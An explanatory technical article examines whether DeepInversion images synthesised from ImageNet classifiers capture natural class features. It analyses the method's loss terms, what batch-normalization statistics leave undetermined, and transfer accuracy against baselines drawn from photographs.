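# Cross-architecture transfer as a test of what DeepInversion images capture

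## What it means to invert a classifier, and what recognition by a second network tests

DeepInversion is a method for making images from a trained image classifier without access to any photographs. *Dreaming to Distill* (Yin, Molchanov and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a way to train or compress a second network when the original training photographs are private or too bulky to share. The method starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the classifier assigns the image to a chosen class, such as "volcano". The resulting images may show the class as it looks in the world, or they may consist of patterns that this particular classifier happens to respond to. The main test is to show the images to a network that was not used to make them.

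### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Its input is the picture's pixel values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, or 150,528 values in all. The classifier outputs one score per class, and the class with the highest score is its predicted label. Top-1 accuracy is the share of pictures for which that label is correct.

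Most of the classifiers in this literature learned from the same photographs, which come from ImageNet, a collection of some 14 million labelled images. An annual competition used a subset with 1,000 classes from 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers searched the web for candidate pictures of each category, then paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to confirm that the pictures showed the object. The version in use since 2012 has 1,281,167 training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs, each with a single label. The classes include 120 breeds of dog, so a network that does well on them needs features fine enough to distinguish similar breeds.

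DeepInversion works on convolutional networks, which pass a picture through a stack of layers, each with a set of small filters. A filter slides across the output of the layer below and computes a number at every position, high where the local pattern matches the filter and low elsewhere. The resulting grid of numbers is called a feature map, and each filter's place in the layer is called a feature channel. An early channel might respond to vertical edges, and a later one to fur or dogs' ears. The filters consist of adjustable numbers called weights, which are learned in training rather than designed by hand.

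The last layer turns the features into a score for each class. The softmax then converts these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. A class's probability can therefore rise without its score rising, if the scores of other classes fall. For example, if a network with three classes returns scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first class has a probability of about 67%. If only the other two scores change, to −3 and −4, that probability rises to 99%. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximised the raw score for this reason. DeepInversion uses a classification loss such as cross-entropy, which depends on the probability, so optimisation can raise the target class's probability partly by removing image features that support other classes.

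### What batch normalization leaves behind

Batch normalization is a step inside the network that keeps each channel's values in a steady range while the weights change. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) devised it in *Batch Normalization* to speed up training, which proceeds in small batches of photographs. For each channel, the step computes the mean μ and variance σ² of the values across every photograph in the batch and every position in the feature map. It then replaces each value x with (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and rescales and shifts the result using two numbers that the network learns. With a batch of 32 photographs and a feature map of 56 by 56 positions, each channel's mean and variance summarise 100,352 values.

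A trained network often has to classify a single picture, and its answer should not depend on which other pictures are in the batch. It therefore uses a fixed mean and variance for each channel, averaged over many training batches. These batch-normalization statistics are already stored in the trained network, and they record how strongly each channel responded, on average, to real photographs. DeepInversion uses them to penalise a batch of images whose channel means and variances differ from the stored ones.

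### Changing the pixels instead of the weights

Training adjusts the network's weights and leaves the photographs unchanged. For each batch, an algorithm called back-propagation computes how the error would change if each weight rose slightly, and the optimiser then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error.

Inversion keeps the trained weights fixed and changes the image instead. Back-propagation computes how the class score would change if each pixel value rose slightly, and the optimiser uses this to adjust the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues sought the image I that maximises S(I) − λ‖I‖², where S(I) is the score of the chosen class, ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on extreme values. Yin and colleagues started from random noise and updated the pixels 20,000 times for each batch of ImageNet-sized images.

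A toy case shows where the resulting picture comes from. Let the score be a weighted sum of the pixels, w·I + b, with one weight per pixel. Setting the derivative of w·I + b − λ‖I‖² to zero gives I = w / 2λ, so the best image is a scaled copy of the weights. No photograph enters the calculation, and the image resembles the class only as far as the weights do. In a deep network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others. Simonyan and colleagues point out, however, that the score is approximately a weighted sum close to any given image, so each small step still adds a pattern determined by the network's weights and the current image.

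### Why the source network cannot judge its own images

The source network is the classifier from which an image is generated, and it nearly always assigns that image to the intended class. In *Dreaming to Distill*, it did so for 100% of the DeepInversion images. It also did so for 100% of the images from DeepDream, an older method that optimises the class score with only simple smoothness penalties and whose results Yin and colleagues describe as easy to identify as unnatural. The source network's accuracy therefore cannot distinguish the two sets of images. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, a later paper on a rival method, call DeepInversion's high score expected, because the method optimises that score. A low score would be informative, since it would mean that the optimisation had failed.

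Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced images that people could not recognise at all, some resembling television static, which a network trained on ImageNet assigned to familiar classes with more than 99% confidence. Their leading hypothesis is that a classifier learns only where to draw boundaries between classes. Those boundaries divide the whole space of possible images, and photographs fill a very small part of that space. The region classified as "lion" can therefore be far larger than the region that photographs of lions occupy. An optimiser seeking a high lion score can stop anywhere in the larger region, and the score does not steer it towards the photographs.

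The images' usefulness for training another network does not settle the matter either, because images can be useful for training without looking like the original photographs. *Data-Free Knowledge Transfer*, a survey by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), separates "data impressions", synthetic samples with visual content similar to the training images, from the wider category of "alternative data", which only have to work as a substitute in training.

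### Showing the image to a second network

Suppose DeepInversion uses network A, a ResNet-50, to produce images for the class "volcano", and network B, the evaluating network, then classifies them. B has its own weights and was not used to produce the images, so the optimiser cannot have tuned the pixels to B's peculiarities. If B chose at random from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it would label about one image in a thousand "volcano". If it labels most of them "volcano", the images must contain something that both networks treat as evidence for that class.

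Transfer accuracy is the share of synthesised images that an evaluating network assigns to the intended class. Yin and colleagues used it to check that their images "do not overfit to just the inverted model". Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used essentially the same measure, which they called a "transferability score", with six evaluating networks in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. Transfer accuracy means little without a real-image baseline, which is the same evaluating network's accuracy on photographs of the same classes. A network that misclassifies three photographs in ten will probably also misclassify some good synthetic images, for reasons unrelated to DeepInversion.

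Agreement proves more when B differs more from A. In the closest case, B shares A's architecture and training and differs only in its random seed, which sets the initial weights. Nguyen and colleagues ran this version of the test in 2014. Agreement here rules out patterns that depend on a single training run, but both networks will probably share any patterns that come from the architecture or the photographs.

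B may instead have a different architecture and have learned from the same photographs and labels. This is the usual test, and a few families of network recur in it:

- VGG, a plain stack of small filters;
- Inception, which runs filters of several sizes side by side (its first version was called GoogLeNet);
- ResNet, which adds shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer;
- DenseNet, which feeds each layer the outputs of earlier ones;
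- MobileNet, a light design for phones.

In names such as ResNet-50 and VGG-11, the number is usually the layer count. These designs differ considerably, but *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that every group in the competition trained on the same images. If the photographs of some class nearly always share a background, five architectures can all learn the background, which would make their agreement much weaker evidence than five independent judgments.

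CLIP goes further, because both its training set and its objective are different. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet. It places images and text in one shared space and classifies an image by finding the class whose text description lies nearest. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes. CLIP did not train on ImageNet's labels, so it cannot have picked up their quirks that way. But it is still a neural network trained on images from the web, which is also where ImageNet's photographs come from. CLIP also differs from a ResNet in several ways at once, so when it fails to recognise an image, we cannot tell from the failure alone which difference is responsible.

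A person is the most independent judge, and people also set the standard for what a class looks like, since human votes decided which photographs entered ImageNet. But knowing the class name can influence a person's judgment. Nguyen and colleagues observed that viewers who know the class name can often work out why a network chose it for a strange image, though they would never have named it themselves. Asking "does this look like a volcano?" is therefore an easier test than asking "what is this?".

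### Particular to one network, or foreign to people

The transfer test makes it easy to confuse whether a feature is specific to one network with whether it is natural. A model-specific feature is a pattern that one trained network uses as evidence for a class and independently trained networks do not. A non-natural feature raises a network's class score but does not indicate the class to people, and several networks may share it.

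A non-natural feature can be shared by several networks, and a natural one can be specific to a single model. In a DeepInversion image for the class "zebra", faint speckle that raises only network A's score is both model-specific and non-natural, while a striped animal with a head and four legs is neither. A sheet of black and white bars with no animal in it would be non-natural, since a person would call it a pattern of bars, but several networks might well label it "zebra" because bars separate zebras from the other 999 classes. Network A might also rely on the short upright mane, which people recognise, while network B does not use manes and relies on the stripes. An image with a clear mane and poor stripes would then fail with B, even though the mane is a natural feature.

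Networks can share features that are not natural. Nguyen and colleagues evolved their unrecognisable images against one network and then showed them to another. Some images received very high confidence from both networks, while others worked only on the network that had guided their evolution. Recognition by a second network is therefore direct evidence on the first question but only indirect evidence on the second, and how indirect it is depends on what the two networks have in common.

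A non-natural feature is also not necessarily a fault in the method that made the image. Fel and colleagues caution that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network well, and that an image may have to look unnatural to expose a network's spurious features. If the source network identifies zebras by bars alone, a sheet of bars accurately shows what it has learned, even though it is a poor picture of a zebra.

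## How DeepInversion makes an image and what its statistics leave undetermined

DeepInversion changes the pixels of a batch of images to lower the total loss, which is the sum of four penalties. One is high when the source network gives the intended class a low probability, two are high when the image is noisy or has extreme pixel values, and the last is high when the batch's feature averages differ from the stored ones. Very different images can have equally low totals, so the images it produces also depend on the starting noise and the optimiser's path.

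### The four penalties

For an image x̂ and a target class y, Yin and colleagues minimise

L(x̂, y) + α_tv · R_TV(x̂) + α_ℓ2 · R_ℓ2(x̂) + α_f · R_feature(x̂)

where each α is a fixed weight. L is the classification loss. With cross-entropy it equals −log p, where p is the source network's probability for class y. It is 0.69 when p is 50% and 0.01 when p is 99%.

R_TV, the total variation, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. The program makes four copies of the image, shifted by one pixel vertically, horizontally and along each diagonal, and adds up their distances from the original. The sum is large for speckle and small for a smooth sky. R_ℓ2 grows with the size of the pixel values. DeepDream uses the same two terms, so DeepInversion without its last term is DeepDream.

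That last term is the feature-statistics loss:

R_feature(x̂) = Σ_l ‖μ_l(x̂) − m_l‖₂ + Σ_l ‖σ²_l(x̂) − v_l‖₂

For each layer l, μ_l(x̂) contains the synthetic batch's channel means, and m_l contains the stored means. The corresponding variances are σ²_l(x̂) and v_l. The double bars denote Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. As in training, each mean and variance is computed over the whole batch, so no single image has to match the stored values.

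### From noise to picture

Every pixel value starts as a random draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One update then has four steps:

1. The program flips the images at random and shifts them by fewer than 30 pixels, which is known as jitter.
2. It passes them through the source network and records the class probabilities and the channel means and variances.
3. It adds up the penalties and uses back-propagation to find how each pixel affects the total.
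4. Adam, a standard optimiser, changes the pixels. It scales each pixel's step by the recent size of that pixel's gradient, so pixels with weak and strong gradients move roughly equally far.

Flips and jitter are common in this kind of work. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) justify them in *Plug-In Inversion* on the grounds that different views of the same image should receive similar scores. A pattern that raises the "volcano" score only when exactly aligned with the network's filters stops working after the next shift, so thousands of updates should strengthen it little. Jitter does not suppress a pattern that works at any position, such as a texture.

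Yin and colleagues used different settings for different purposes. CIFAR-10, in the first column, is a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Researchers often use it for quick experiments.

| Setting | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, full run | ImageNet, multi-resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source network | VGG-11 or ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 | ResNet50v1.5 |
| Image size in pixels | 32 × 32 | 224 × 224 | 112 × 112, then 224 × 224 |
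| Updates | 2,000 | 20,000 | 2,000, then 1,000 |
| Adam learning rate | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Total-variation weight | 0.000025 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Feature-statistics weight | 1, 5, 10 or 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the full ImageNet run, eight GPUs generated images in batches of 1,216, or 152 per GPU, and each batch took two hours. At that rate, 215,000 images took about 2,800 GPU-hours. The weight on R_ℓ2 was either 0 or 0.01.

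The multi-resolution variant reduces this to about 260. It optimises a small image, enlarges it by repeating pixels, and then optimises the enlarged image. It produces 84 images in six minutes on one processor. Ghiasi and colleagues, who use a similar "zoom" throughout their method, observed that the early low-resolution steps seem to set the overall structure and later steps refine the texture. Without zoom, their example image split the object at the image's edges.

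The transfer test in *Dreaming to Distill* used images from the full run on ResNet-50. To train another network, the same team made 140,000 images from ResNet50v1.5. Each was equally likely to come from the multi-resolution variant or from a short run of 2,000 updates at full size. The team also clipped these images' pixels to the range a real picture can have. Because the two sets came from different networks and were made differently, a result for one may not hold for the other.

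The weights also affect what the images look like. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues searched for the weights that gave the most accurate student (a new network trained on the synthetic images), and noticed that the style of the images changed with the settings. Ghiasi and colleagues report that the best weights "vary wildly" between architectures and training sets. Their own method avoids such tuning, so they had reason to stress the problem, but the feature-statistics weights in the table do differ by factors of 100 or more between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

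### Only the classification loss depends on the class

The stored means and variances cover photographs of every class together. A batch of volcano images and a batch of zebra images therefore have the same targets m_l and v_l, and the same two smoothness penalties apply to both. In the total loss, only L depends on y.

Liu and colleagues make this separation explicit in their survey. One can optimise an image under the other penalties alone and then use whatever label the network predicts. To choose the class in advance, one must add a cross-entropy term.

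The stored figures are exponential moving averages, which each training batch updates slightly, as *Partial transfusion* (2021) explains. PyTorch, the library that supplied the source networks for the full ImageNet run, by default computes each new figure as 0.9 times the old value plus 0.1 times the new batch's value. Under that rule, the last 44 batches contribute 99% of the result. Training draws its batches at random from all classes, so the result still approximates the average over the whole training set.

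Cross-entropy also has little effect once the source network is confident. Its derivative with respect to the target class's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the network assigns to that class. Raising the score therefore lowers the loss at a rate of 0.5 when p is 50%, but only 0.01 when p is 99%. If a lion's face is enough to bring the probability to 99%, adding a body would barely lower the classification loss, and the remaining updates would mostly reduce the other penalties.

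The images Yin and colleagues describe fit this account. They show detailed bear heads and distinctive fur and feather patterns, while the backgrounds are mostly simplified to green for grass or blue for ocean. One explanation they offer is that a trained classifier keeps only the information it needs to choose the right label. Another is that every image starts from the same kind of Gaussian noise, which may make the images more alike.

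### A channel that is on at half its positions

Different feature maps can have the same mean and variance. Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 0.5 and a stored variance of 0.25, and its feature map has 4 by 4 positions. Any map with eight 1s and eight 0s matches both exactly, wherever the 1s are. The mean is 8/16 = 0.5, and every value lies 0.5 from the mean, so the variance is 0.5² = 0.25.

There are 12,870 ways to place eight 1s on sixteen positions, and this channel's loss is zero for all of them. The 1s can fill the left half of the map, form a checkerboard or lie scattered at random. If the channel responds to fur, an image of one compact dog can have the same loss as an image of sixteen square patches, half of them furry. In a batch of two images, one map could be all 1s and the other all 0s.

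The values can also differ without changing the mean or variance. Suppose one eighth of the positions hold 1.5, another eighth hold −0.5, and the rest hold 0.5. The mean is again 0.5 and the variance 0.25. If feature values followed a Gaussian distribution, as Yin and colleagues assume, the mean and variance would determine the distribution completely, but nothing in the loss enforces that shape.

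The stored statistics also don't show how channels vary together. For example, if a fur channel and an eye channel are each active at half their positions, those positions could be identical or not overlap at all, and each channel's mean and variance would be the same.

Deeper layers remove part of this freedom. A deep filter combines several channels over an area of the picture, so a "dog's face" channel might respond only where eyes and fur occur in the right arrangement. The stored mean and variance of that channel limit how often and how strongly the arrangement occurs, but they still don't determine where the faces appear. The classification loss does little to determine this either, because a ResNet averages each of its final channels over all positions before it computes the class scores, as *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm* (2020) describes. We should therefore expect DeepInversion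 to reproduce textures and parts more reliably than the layout of a whole animal.

Ghiasi and colleagues saw something like this when they inverted a ResNet-50 without first restricting the optimisation to the centre of the picture. Most of the recognisable content scattered towards the edges, which they attribute to the network's insensitivity to shifts. That experiment did not use the feature-statistics loss, and its ResNet-50 was trained to resist small malicious changes to its input. In a separate comparison, they found that DeepInversion gave natural-looking colours and textures, but some images were confusing or did not clearly show the intended class. The comparison covered only a few classes and came from the inventors of a rival method, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

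### Counting the constraints

We can compare the number of stored statistics with the number of pixel values they are supposed to constrain. ResNet-50 starts with a 64-channel convolutional layer, followed by four groups of 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks. Each block has three convolutional layers, the last with four times as many channels as each of the others. In the first group, each block has 64 + 64 + 256 = 384 channels, and the first shortcut has a convolution with another 256, so the group has 3 × 384 + 256 = 1,408 channels. The same calculation gives 3,584, 10,240 and 11,264 for the other groups.

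Together with the initial 64, that makes 26,560 normalized channels, each with a mean and a variance, so ResNet-50 stores 53,120 numbers.

| Images in the batch | Pixel values | Pixel values per stored number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,528 | 2.8 |
| 64 | 9,633,792 | 181 |
| 1,216 | 183,042,048 | 3,446 |

Other architectures give similar figures. *Partial transfusion* reports 83,648 trainable batch-normalization parameters in DenseNet-121, a scale and a shift for each channel. Each channel also has one mean and one variance, so the network stores 83,648 statistics as well, which is still well below the number of pixel values in one image.

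If all 53,120 conditions for ResNet-50 were independent and an exact match existed, the solutions for a single image of 150,528 pixel values would typically form a set with 97,408 dimensions, the difference between the two numbers. This count is rough because the conditions are not linear, some may be redundant, and the optimiser only approximates a match. It still shows that the stored statistics cannot determine the images by themselves. The smoothness penalties and the classification loss narrow the choice further, but neither compares the image with any photograph.

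### Why a batch of one should do badly

Large batches seem likely to work better than small ones, even though a single image is the most tightly constrained case by this count. The argument that follows is an inference from the form of the loss, not a result that Yin and colleagues report.

An idealised channel might equal 1 everywhere on a photograph of a dog and 0 everywhere on any other photograph. ImageNet has 120 dog breeds among its 1,000 classes, so with equal numbers of photographs per class, the stored mean would be 0.12 and the stored variance 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.106. A batch with one good image per class would match both figures exactly, because 120 of its 1,000 images would show dogs.

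Suppose the batch is a single image of a volcano. To match the stored averages, 12% of the positions in its feature map would have to respond as if a dog were there. The same applies to every other channel, so this one image would have to produce the average responses to feathers, wheels, keyboards and the other features found across all the classes. Alternatively, the optimiser can leave the statistics unmatched, which raises the loss, or find patterns that produce the right averages without showing any of these things.

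The argument depends on the mix of classes as well as the number of images. Sixty-four volcano images would also need a dog-like response at 12% of their positions, whereas 64 images of different classes could get most of that response from seven or eight dog images. A large batch has more freedom per stored number, but it also allows a natural set of images to satisfy the loss.

### Statistics from a hundred photographs

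Yin and colleagues also tested how precise the statistics need to be. They passed a random selection of CIFAR-10 photographs through the source network, a VGG-11, and computed the channel means and variances from those photographs alone. They then ran DeepInversion with these statistics in place of the stored ones, trained a new VGG-11 on the resulting images, and measured its accuracy.

| Source of the statistics | Student accuracy |
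|---|---|
| 1 photograph | 61.78% |
| 10 photographs | 80.94% |
| 100 photographs | 83.64% |
| 1,000 photographs | 84.53% |
| Stored batch-normalization statistics | 84.44% |

Statistics estimated from a hundred photographs work almost as well as the stored ones, and those from a thousand work just as well. Even statistics from one photograph help a lot, since DeepDream images, which use no feature statistics, gave a student of the same design only 36.59% accuracy in another of the team's experiments. The statistics probably help because they keep the synthetic images' feature values in a range that real pictures produce, which requires only a rough estimate.

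This fits the view that the stored statistics are a coarse summary. They hold no detail that only the full training set could provide, or at least none that improved the student. But student accuracy does not measure how the images look, and CIFAR-10 is an easy case because a hundred photographs include about ten from each class. On ImageNet, a hundred photographs would miss at least 900 of the 1,000 classes.

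### Adaptive DeepInversion

Repeated runs of DeepInversion can produce many similar images. Adaptive DeepInversion is a variant that aims for more variety by bringing in the student while it is still learning. It adds another penalty to the loss:

R_compete(x̂) = 1 − JS(p_T(x̂), p_S(x̂))

Here p_T is the set of class probabilities from the source network, which Yin and colleagues call the teacher, and p_S is the set from the student. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average of the divergences from p_T and p_S to their midpoint. It is zero when the two networks give identical probabilities and highest when they put all their probability on different classes, so the penalty falls as the networks disagree more. The penalty's weight was 0.2 on ImageNet and 10 on CIFAR-10.

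The total still includes the classification loss, so the source network must recognise the intended class. The optimiser can lower both terms only with images that the source network classifies correctly and the student misclassifies. Such images contain something the student has not yet learned, which makes them useful for training it. In the ImageNet class "hand-held computer", this competition led to images with features of hands. Competition also made up for poor statistics. When the statistics came from a single CIFAR-10 photograph, the student reached 84.28% accuracy with competition and 61.78% without it.

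Hands naturally appear around a hand-held computer. But a student can also fail on an image because the image relies on a pattern peculiar to the source network, and R_compete rewards both kinds of failure equally. Adaptive DeepInversion directly favors images that a second network fails to recognize. If evaluating networks that resemble the student also did badly on these images, the selection would be part of the reason. The transfer test by Yin and colleagues avoids this problem because it used images from ordinary DeepInversion.

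### Where features of the source network can enter

Patterns peculiar to the source network can enter an image most obviously through the classification loss, which rewards any pattern that raises that network's probability for the class. They can also enter through the feature-statistics loss, which carries information about real photographs only as the source network's filters measured them. Two pictures that produce the same values in every channel have the same feature-statistics loss, however different they look to a person. A batch could match all of ResNet-50's stored statistics and still produce quite unusual feature values in a VGG-11, because VGG-11 has different filters. The statistics also leave some properties undetermined, such as the position of parts and the way features combine, and patterns peculiar to the source network can shape these too.

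One remedy is MixMix, a method from Liu and colleagues that uses the batch-normalization statistics of several trained networks so that the images generalise to more models. This reduces the advantage of patterns that suit only one of the networks, though patterns that all of them share would remain.

The feature-statistics loss also limits which networks can serve as the source. Vision transformers, which classify a picture by cutting it into patches and relating them to one another, usually use layer normalization. This computes a fresh mean and variance for each input and stores no running averages, so there are no values for m_l and v_l. Ghiasi and colleagues point out that this rules out transformers, networks built from multi-layer perceptrons and even some convolutional networks. To compare their own method with another on a transformer, they had to drop the feature-statistics loss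 and use DeepDream.

For networks without batch normalization, Yin and colleagues suggest that one could compute substitute statistics from a few photographs, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment. The method would then need photographs as well as the trained network. A standard vision transformer can still evaluate the finished images, since classifying an image requires no stored statistics.

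## Recognition by other convolutional networks trained on ImageNet

In a 2019 test by Yin and colleagues, four convolutional networks that had no part in making DeepInversion's images assigned between 80% and 94% of them to the intended class. This remains the main evidence that the method captures more than the quirks of its source network. But the same four architectures classify only about 69% to 77% of photographs correctly. The synthetic images seem easier for them than real ones, which is odd for realistic pictures and affects how we should interpret the high scores.

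### The original test

Yin and colleagues generated images from a ResNet-50 and classified them with four other networks trained on ImageNet. They did the same with DeepDream images.

| Network | DeepInversion images | DeepDream images | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (source) | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 28.0% | 66.4 |
| Inception-V3 | 92.7% | 27.6% | 65.1 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 90.9% | 13.9% | 77.0 |
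| VGG-11 | 80.1% | 6.7% | 73.4 |

Even 6.7% is far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing, so DeepDream images contain some class evidence that other networks also use. DeepInversion's transfer accuracy is 65 to 77 percentage points higher than DeepDream's. The two methods differ only in the feature-statistics loss, so that loss probably accounts for most of the gain.

"Dreaming to Distill" concludes that the images generalise to a range of models and do not overfit to the inverted one. Most of the images do contain evidence for their class that both ResNet-50 and each of the other networks recognise. But top-1 accuracy only measures whether the evidence for the correct class outweighs the evidence for every other class, so an image can pass and still contain patterns that only ResNet-50 responds to. For example, a clear bear's head surrounded by meaningless speckle would pass. The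 test shows that most images don't consist only of model-specific features, but they could still contain many of them.

Yin and colleagues do not say how many images they tested. If they used one batch of 1,216, the 95% margin of sampling error would be about 1 point for ResNet-18 and 2 points for VGG-11; with 100 images, it would be about 5 and 8 points. VGG-11's 14-point deficit against ResNet-18 is probably real either way, but the 1.7-point difference between ResNet-18 and Inception-V3 could be due to chance.

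The choice of classes may matter more. A network makes fewer mistakes on a class with no close lookalikes than on one of ImageNet's 120 dog breeds. The paper does not report which classes the test covered or whether anyone selected the images, and it gives no accuracy on photographs for comparison.

### Photographs as the baseline

Published accuracies on ImageNet's validation photographs provide a rough baseline. Yin and colleagues give 69.8% for ResNet-18 and 76.1% for ResNet-50, their source networks. PyTorch's documentation lists about 77.3% for Inception-V3, 71.9% for MobileNet-V2 and 69.0% for VGG-11. Yin and colleagues do not say which trained copies of these last three they used. Their "VGG-11" may be the version with batch normalization, as it was in their CIFAR-10 experiments, but PyTorch's copy of that version scores only about a point higher.

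All four networks recognise the synthetic images more often than photographs. ResNet-18 misclassifies 30.2% of photographs but only 5.6% of DeepInversion images.

Selection explains part of this difference. ResNet-50 classifies all the synthetic images correctly but misclassifies 23.9% of the validation photographs, and photographs that one network gets wrong are often hard for others too. A fairer comparison would use only photographs that ResNet-50 classifies correctly. Görgün and colleagues used correctly classified photographs as the reference for their CLIP test.

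Yin and colleagues don't report how often ResNet-18 is right on the photographs that ResNet-50 classifies correctly, but the published accuracies set an upper limit. ResNet-18 is right on 69.8% of all photographs and ResNet-50 on 76.1%, so ResNet-18 can be right on at most 69.8 / 76.1 = 91.7% of those that ResNet-50 gets right. It would reach that limit only if ResNet-50 were also right on every photograph that ResNet-18 classifies correctly.

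| Evaluating network | All photographs | Photographs ResNet-50 gets right, upper limit | DeepInversion images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 91.7% | 94.4% |
| Inception-V3 | 77.3% | 100% | 92.7% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 71.9% | 94.5% | 90.9% |
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | 90.7% | 80.1% |

ResNet-18's accuracy on the synthetic images exceeds even the upper limit, so selection cannot explain the whole difference, assuming the test covered the classes about evenly. The other three networks fall below their limits, so we can't tell whether they would do better on the synthetic images or on the matching photographs. VGG-11 may well recognise DeepInversion images less often than photographs of comparable difficulty.

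Training photographs are another possible baseline, since DeepInversion is meant to imitate the training set and networks usually do better on pictures they were trained on. *Dataset Distillation via Curriculum Data Synthesis in Large Data Era* (2023) reports that PyTorch's MobileNet-V2 classifies 82.16% of ImageNet training photographs correctly. That is about ten percentage points above its validation accuracy, but below the 90.9% that Yin and colleagues found for DeepInversion images.

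The most likely explanation is that the synthetic images exaggerate the evidence for their class. In a photograph, the labelled object may be small, half hidden or next to something that belongs to another class. The optimiser removes such difficulties because anything that supports another class raises the classification loss, and it can also repeat or enlarge whatever supports the intended class. The result may resemble a caricature, which people can find easier to recognise than a photograph even though it is less realistic.

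If DeepInversion images were indistinguishable from ordinary photographs, we would expect evaluating networks to make about as many mistakes on them as on photographs. A transfer accuracy above the real-image baseline is therefore not a sign of exceptional realism. The features that the networks share may not be natural. In face recognition, *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025) found that evaluating networks wrongly accepted most of a set of inverted images that should have counted as failures.

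### Why VGG-11 recognised fewer images

VGG-11's 80.1% accuracy could mean that its architecture differs more from ResNet-50's, so the two networks share fewer features. Or VGG-11 could be a weaker classifier that makes more mistakes on any images.

Low accuracy on photographs doesn't explain the result by itself, because ResNet-18 is less than a point more accurate on photographs but 14 points more accurate on DeepInversion images. Inception-V3 is much better than ResNet-18 on photographs, yet it did slightly worse on DeepInversion images.

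Odds, the ratio of correct to incorrect classifications, allow a fairer comparison of networks with different baselines. ResNet-18's odds are 2.3 on photographs and 16.9 on DeepInversion images, about a sevenfold increase. The increase is nearly fourfold for Inception-V3 and MobileNet-V2 and only 1.8-fold for VGG-11.

This order fits the idea that gains shrink with architectural distance from the source network. ResNet-18 belongs to the same family as the source network and gains most, while VGG-11 is a much older design without shortcuts and gains least. But four networks are a small sample, and because there is no agreed scale of distance between architectures, it is easy to classify a network as distant after seeing that it did badly.

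ResNet-18, Inception-V3 and MobileNet-V2 all average their final channels over the whole picture, as ResNet-50 does, whereas the standard VGG-11 passes a 7 by 7 grid of final features to layers with separate weights for each position. This difference may affect how well the networks recognize DeepInversion images. If an image has a bird's head in one corner and its wings in another, averaging obscures the odd arrangement, but VGG-11's class scores depend on it. If this conjecture is right, the images VGG-11 misclassifies should have more scattered parts than the rest, which someone could check by looking at them.

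VGG-11 also did worst on the DeepDream images, so the feature-statistics loss cannot be the only source of its difficulty.

A better experiment would reverse the roles of the networks, making images from a VGG and showing them to a ResNet and another VGG. If recognition depends on the distance between architectures, the second VGG should do better than the ResNet, relative to their accuracies on photographs. If VGG-11 is merely weak, it should do badly whichever network the images come from. Yin and colleagues inverted a VGG-16 with batch normalization for an experiment on teaching a network new classes, but they don't report how well other networks recognize those images.

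### The MACO transferability score

Fel and colleagues ran a similar test in 2023 with more evaluating networks and with transformers among the sources, but they did not include DeepInversion. Their own method, MACO ("magnitude constrained optimization"), controls the image differently from DeepInversion.

Any picture can be written as a sum of waves, some with broad stripes and some with fine ones. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average over natural images such as ImageNet's, and the optimiser changes only the phases. This prevents an image from having more fine detail than an average photograph, an excess that makes many optimised images noisy. Each of the 256 steps also crops the image, on average to a quarter of its area, and adds random noise.

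The main comparison is with a 2017 method by Olah and colleagues, labelled Fourier in the tables. It also represents the image as waves, but optimises their magnitudes and phases together and gives extra weight to the broad waves. Fel and colleagues applied it with ten kinds of random transformation.

Each method produced 500 images from each source network, one for each of 500 ImageNet classes. The sources were ViT, a standard vision transformer; FlexiViT, a transformer that can work with patches of different sizes; and ResNetV2, a revised ResNet. Six other trained classifiers, all convolutional, then labelled the images, and their accuracy is the transferability score. ConvNeXt is the most recent of the six, and its design borrows from transformers. Each cell in the table gives the percentage for MACO images first, then the percentage for Fourier images. The last row gives simple means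 of the published scores.

| Evaluating network | Images from FlexiViT | Images from ViT | Images from ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 68 / 38 | 48 / 37 | 93 / 36 |
| VGG16 | 64 / 30 | 50 / 30 | 90 / 20 |
| Xception | 85 / 61 | 73 / 62 | 97 / 64 |
| EfficientNet | 88 / 25 | 63 / 25 | 82 / 21 |
| ConvNeXt | 96 / 52 | 84 / 55 | 93 / 60 |
| DenseNet | 84 / 32 | 66 / 31 | 93 / 25 |
| Average | 81 / 40 | 64 / 40 | 91 / 38 |

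MACO scores higher in all 18 comparisons. With 500 images, the sampling error is at most about 4 points either way, so most of the differences are far too large to be due to chance.

The ResNetV2 column is closest to the test by Yin and colleagues, and its average of 91% is similar to DeepInversion's average of 90% over its four evaluating networks. We can't rank the two methods because the source networks and most of the evaluating networks differ. Still, MACO reaches this level without any batch-normalization statistics. It takes only average magnitudes from photographs, and these contain no information about any particular class or object. High transfer between ImageNet networks therefore doesn't require DeepInversion's much more detailed statistics, and it doesn't prove that those statistics recovered the training images.

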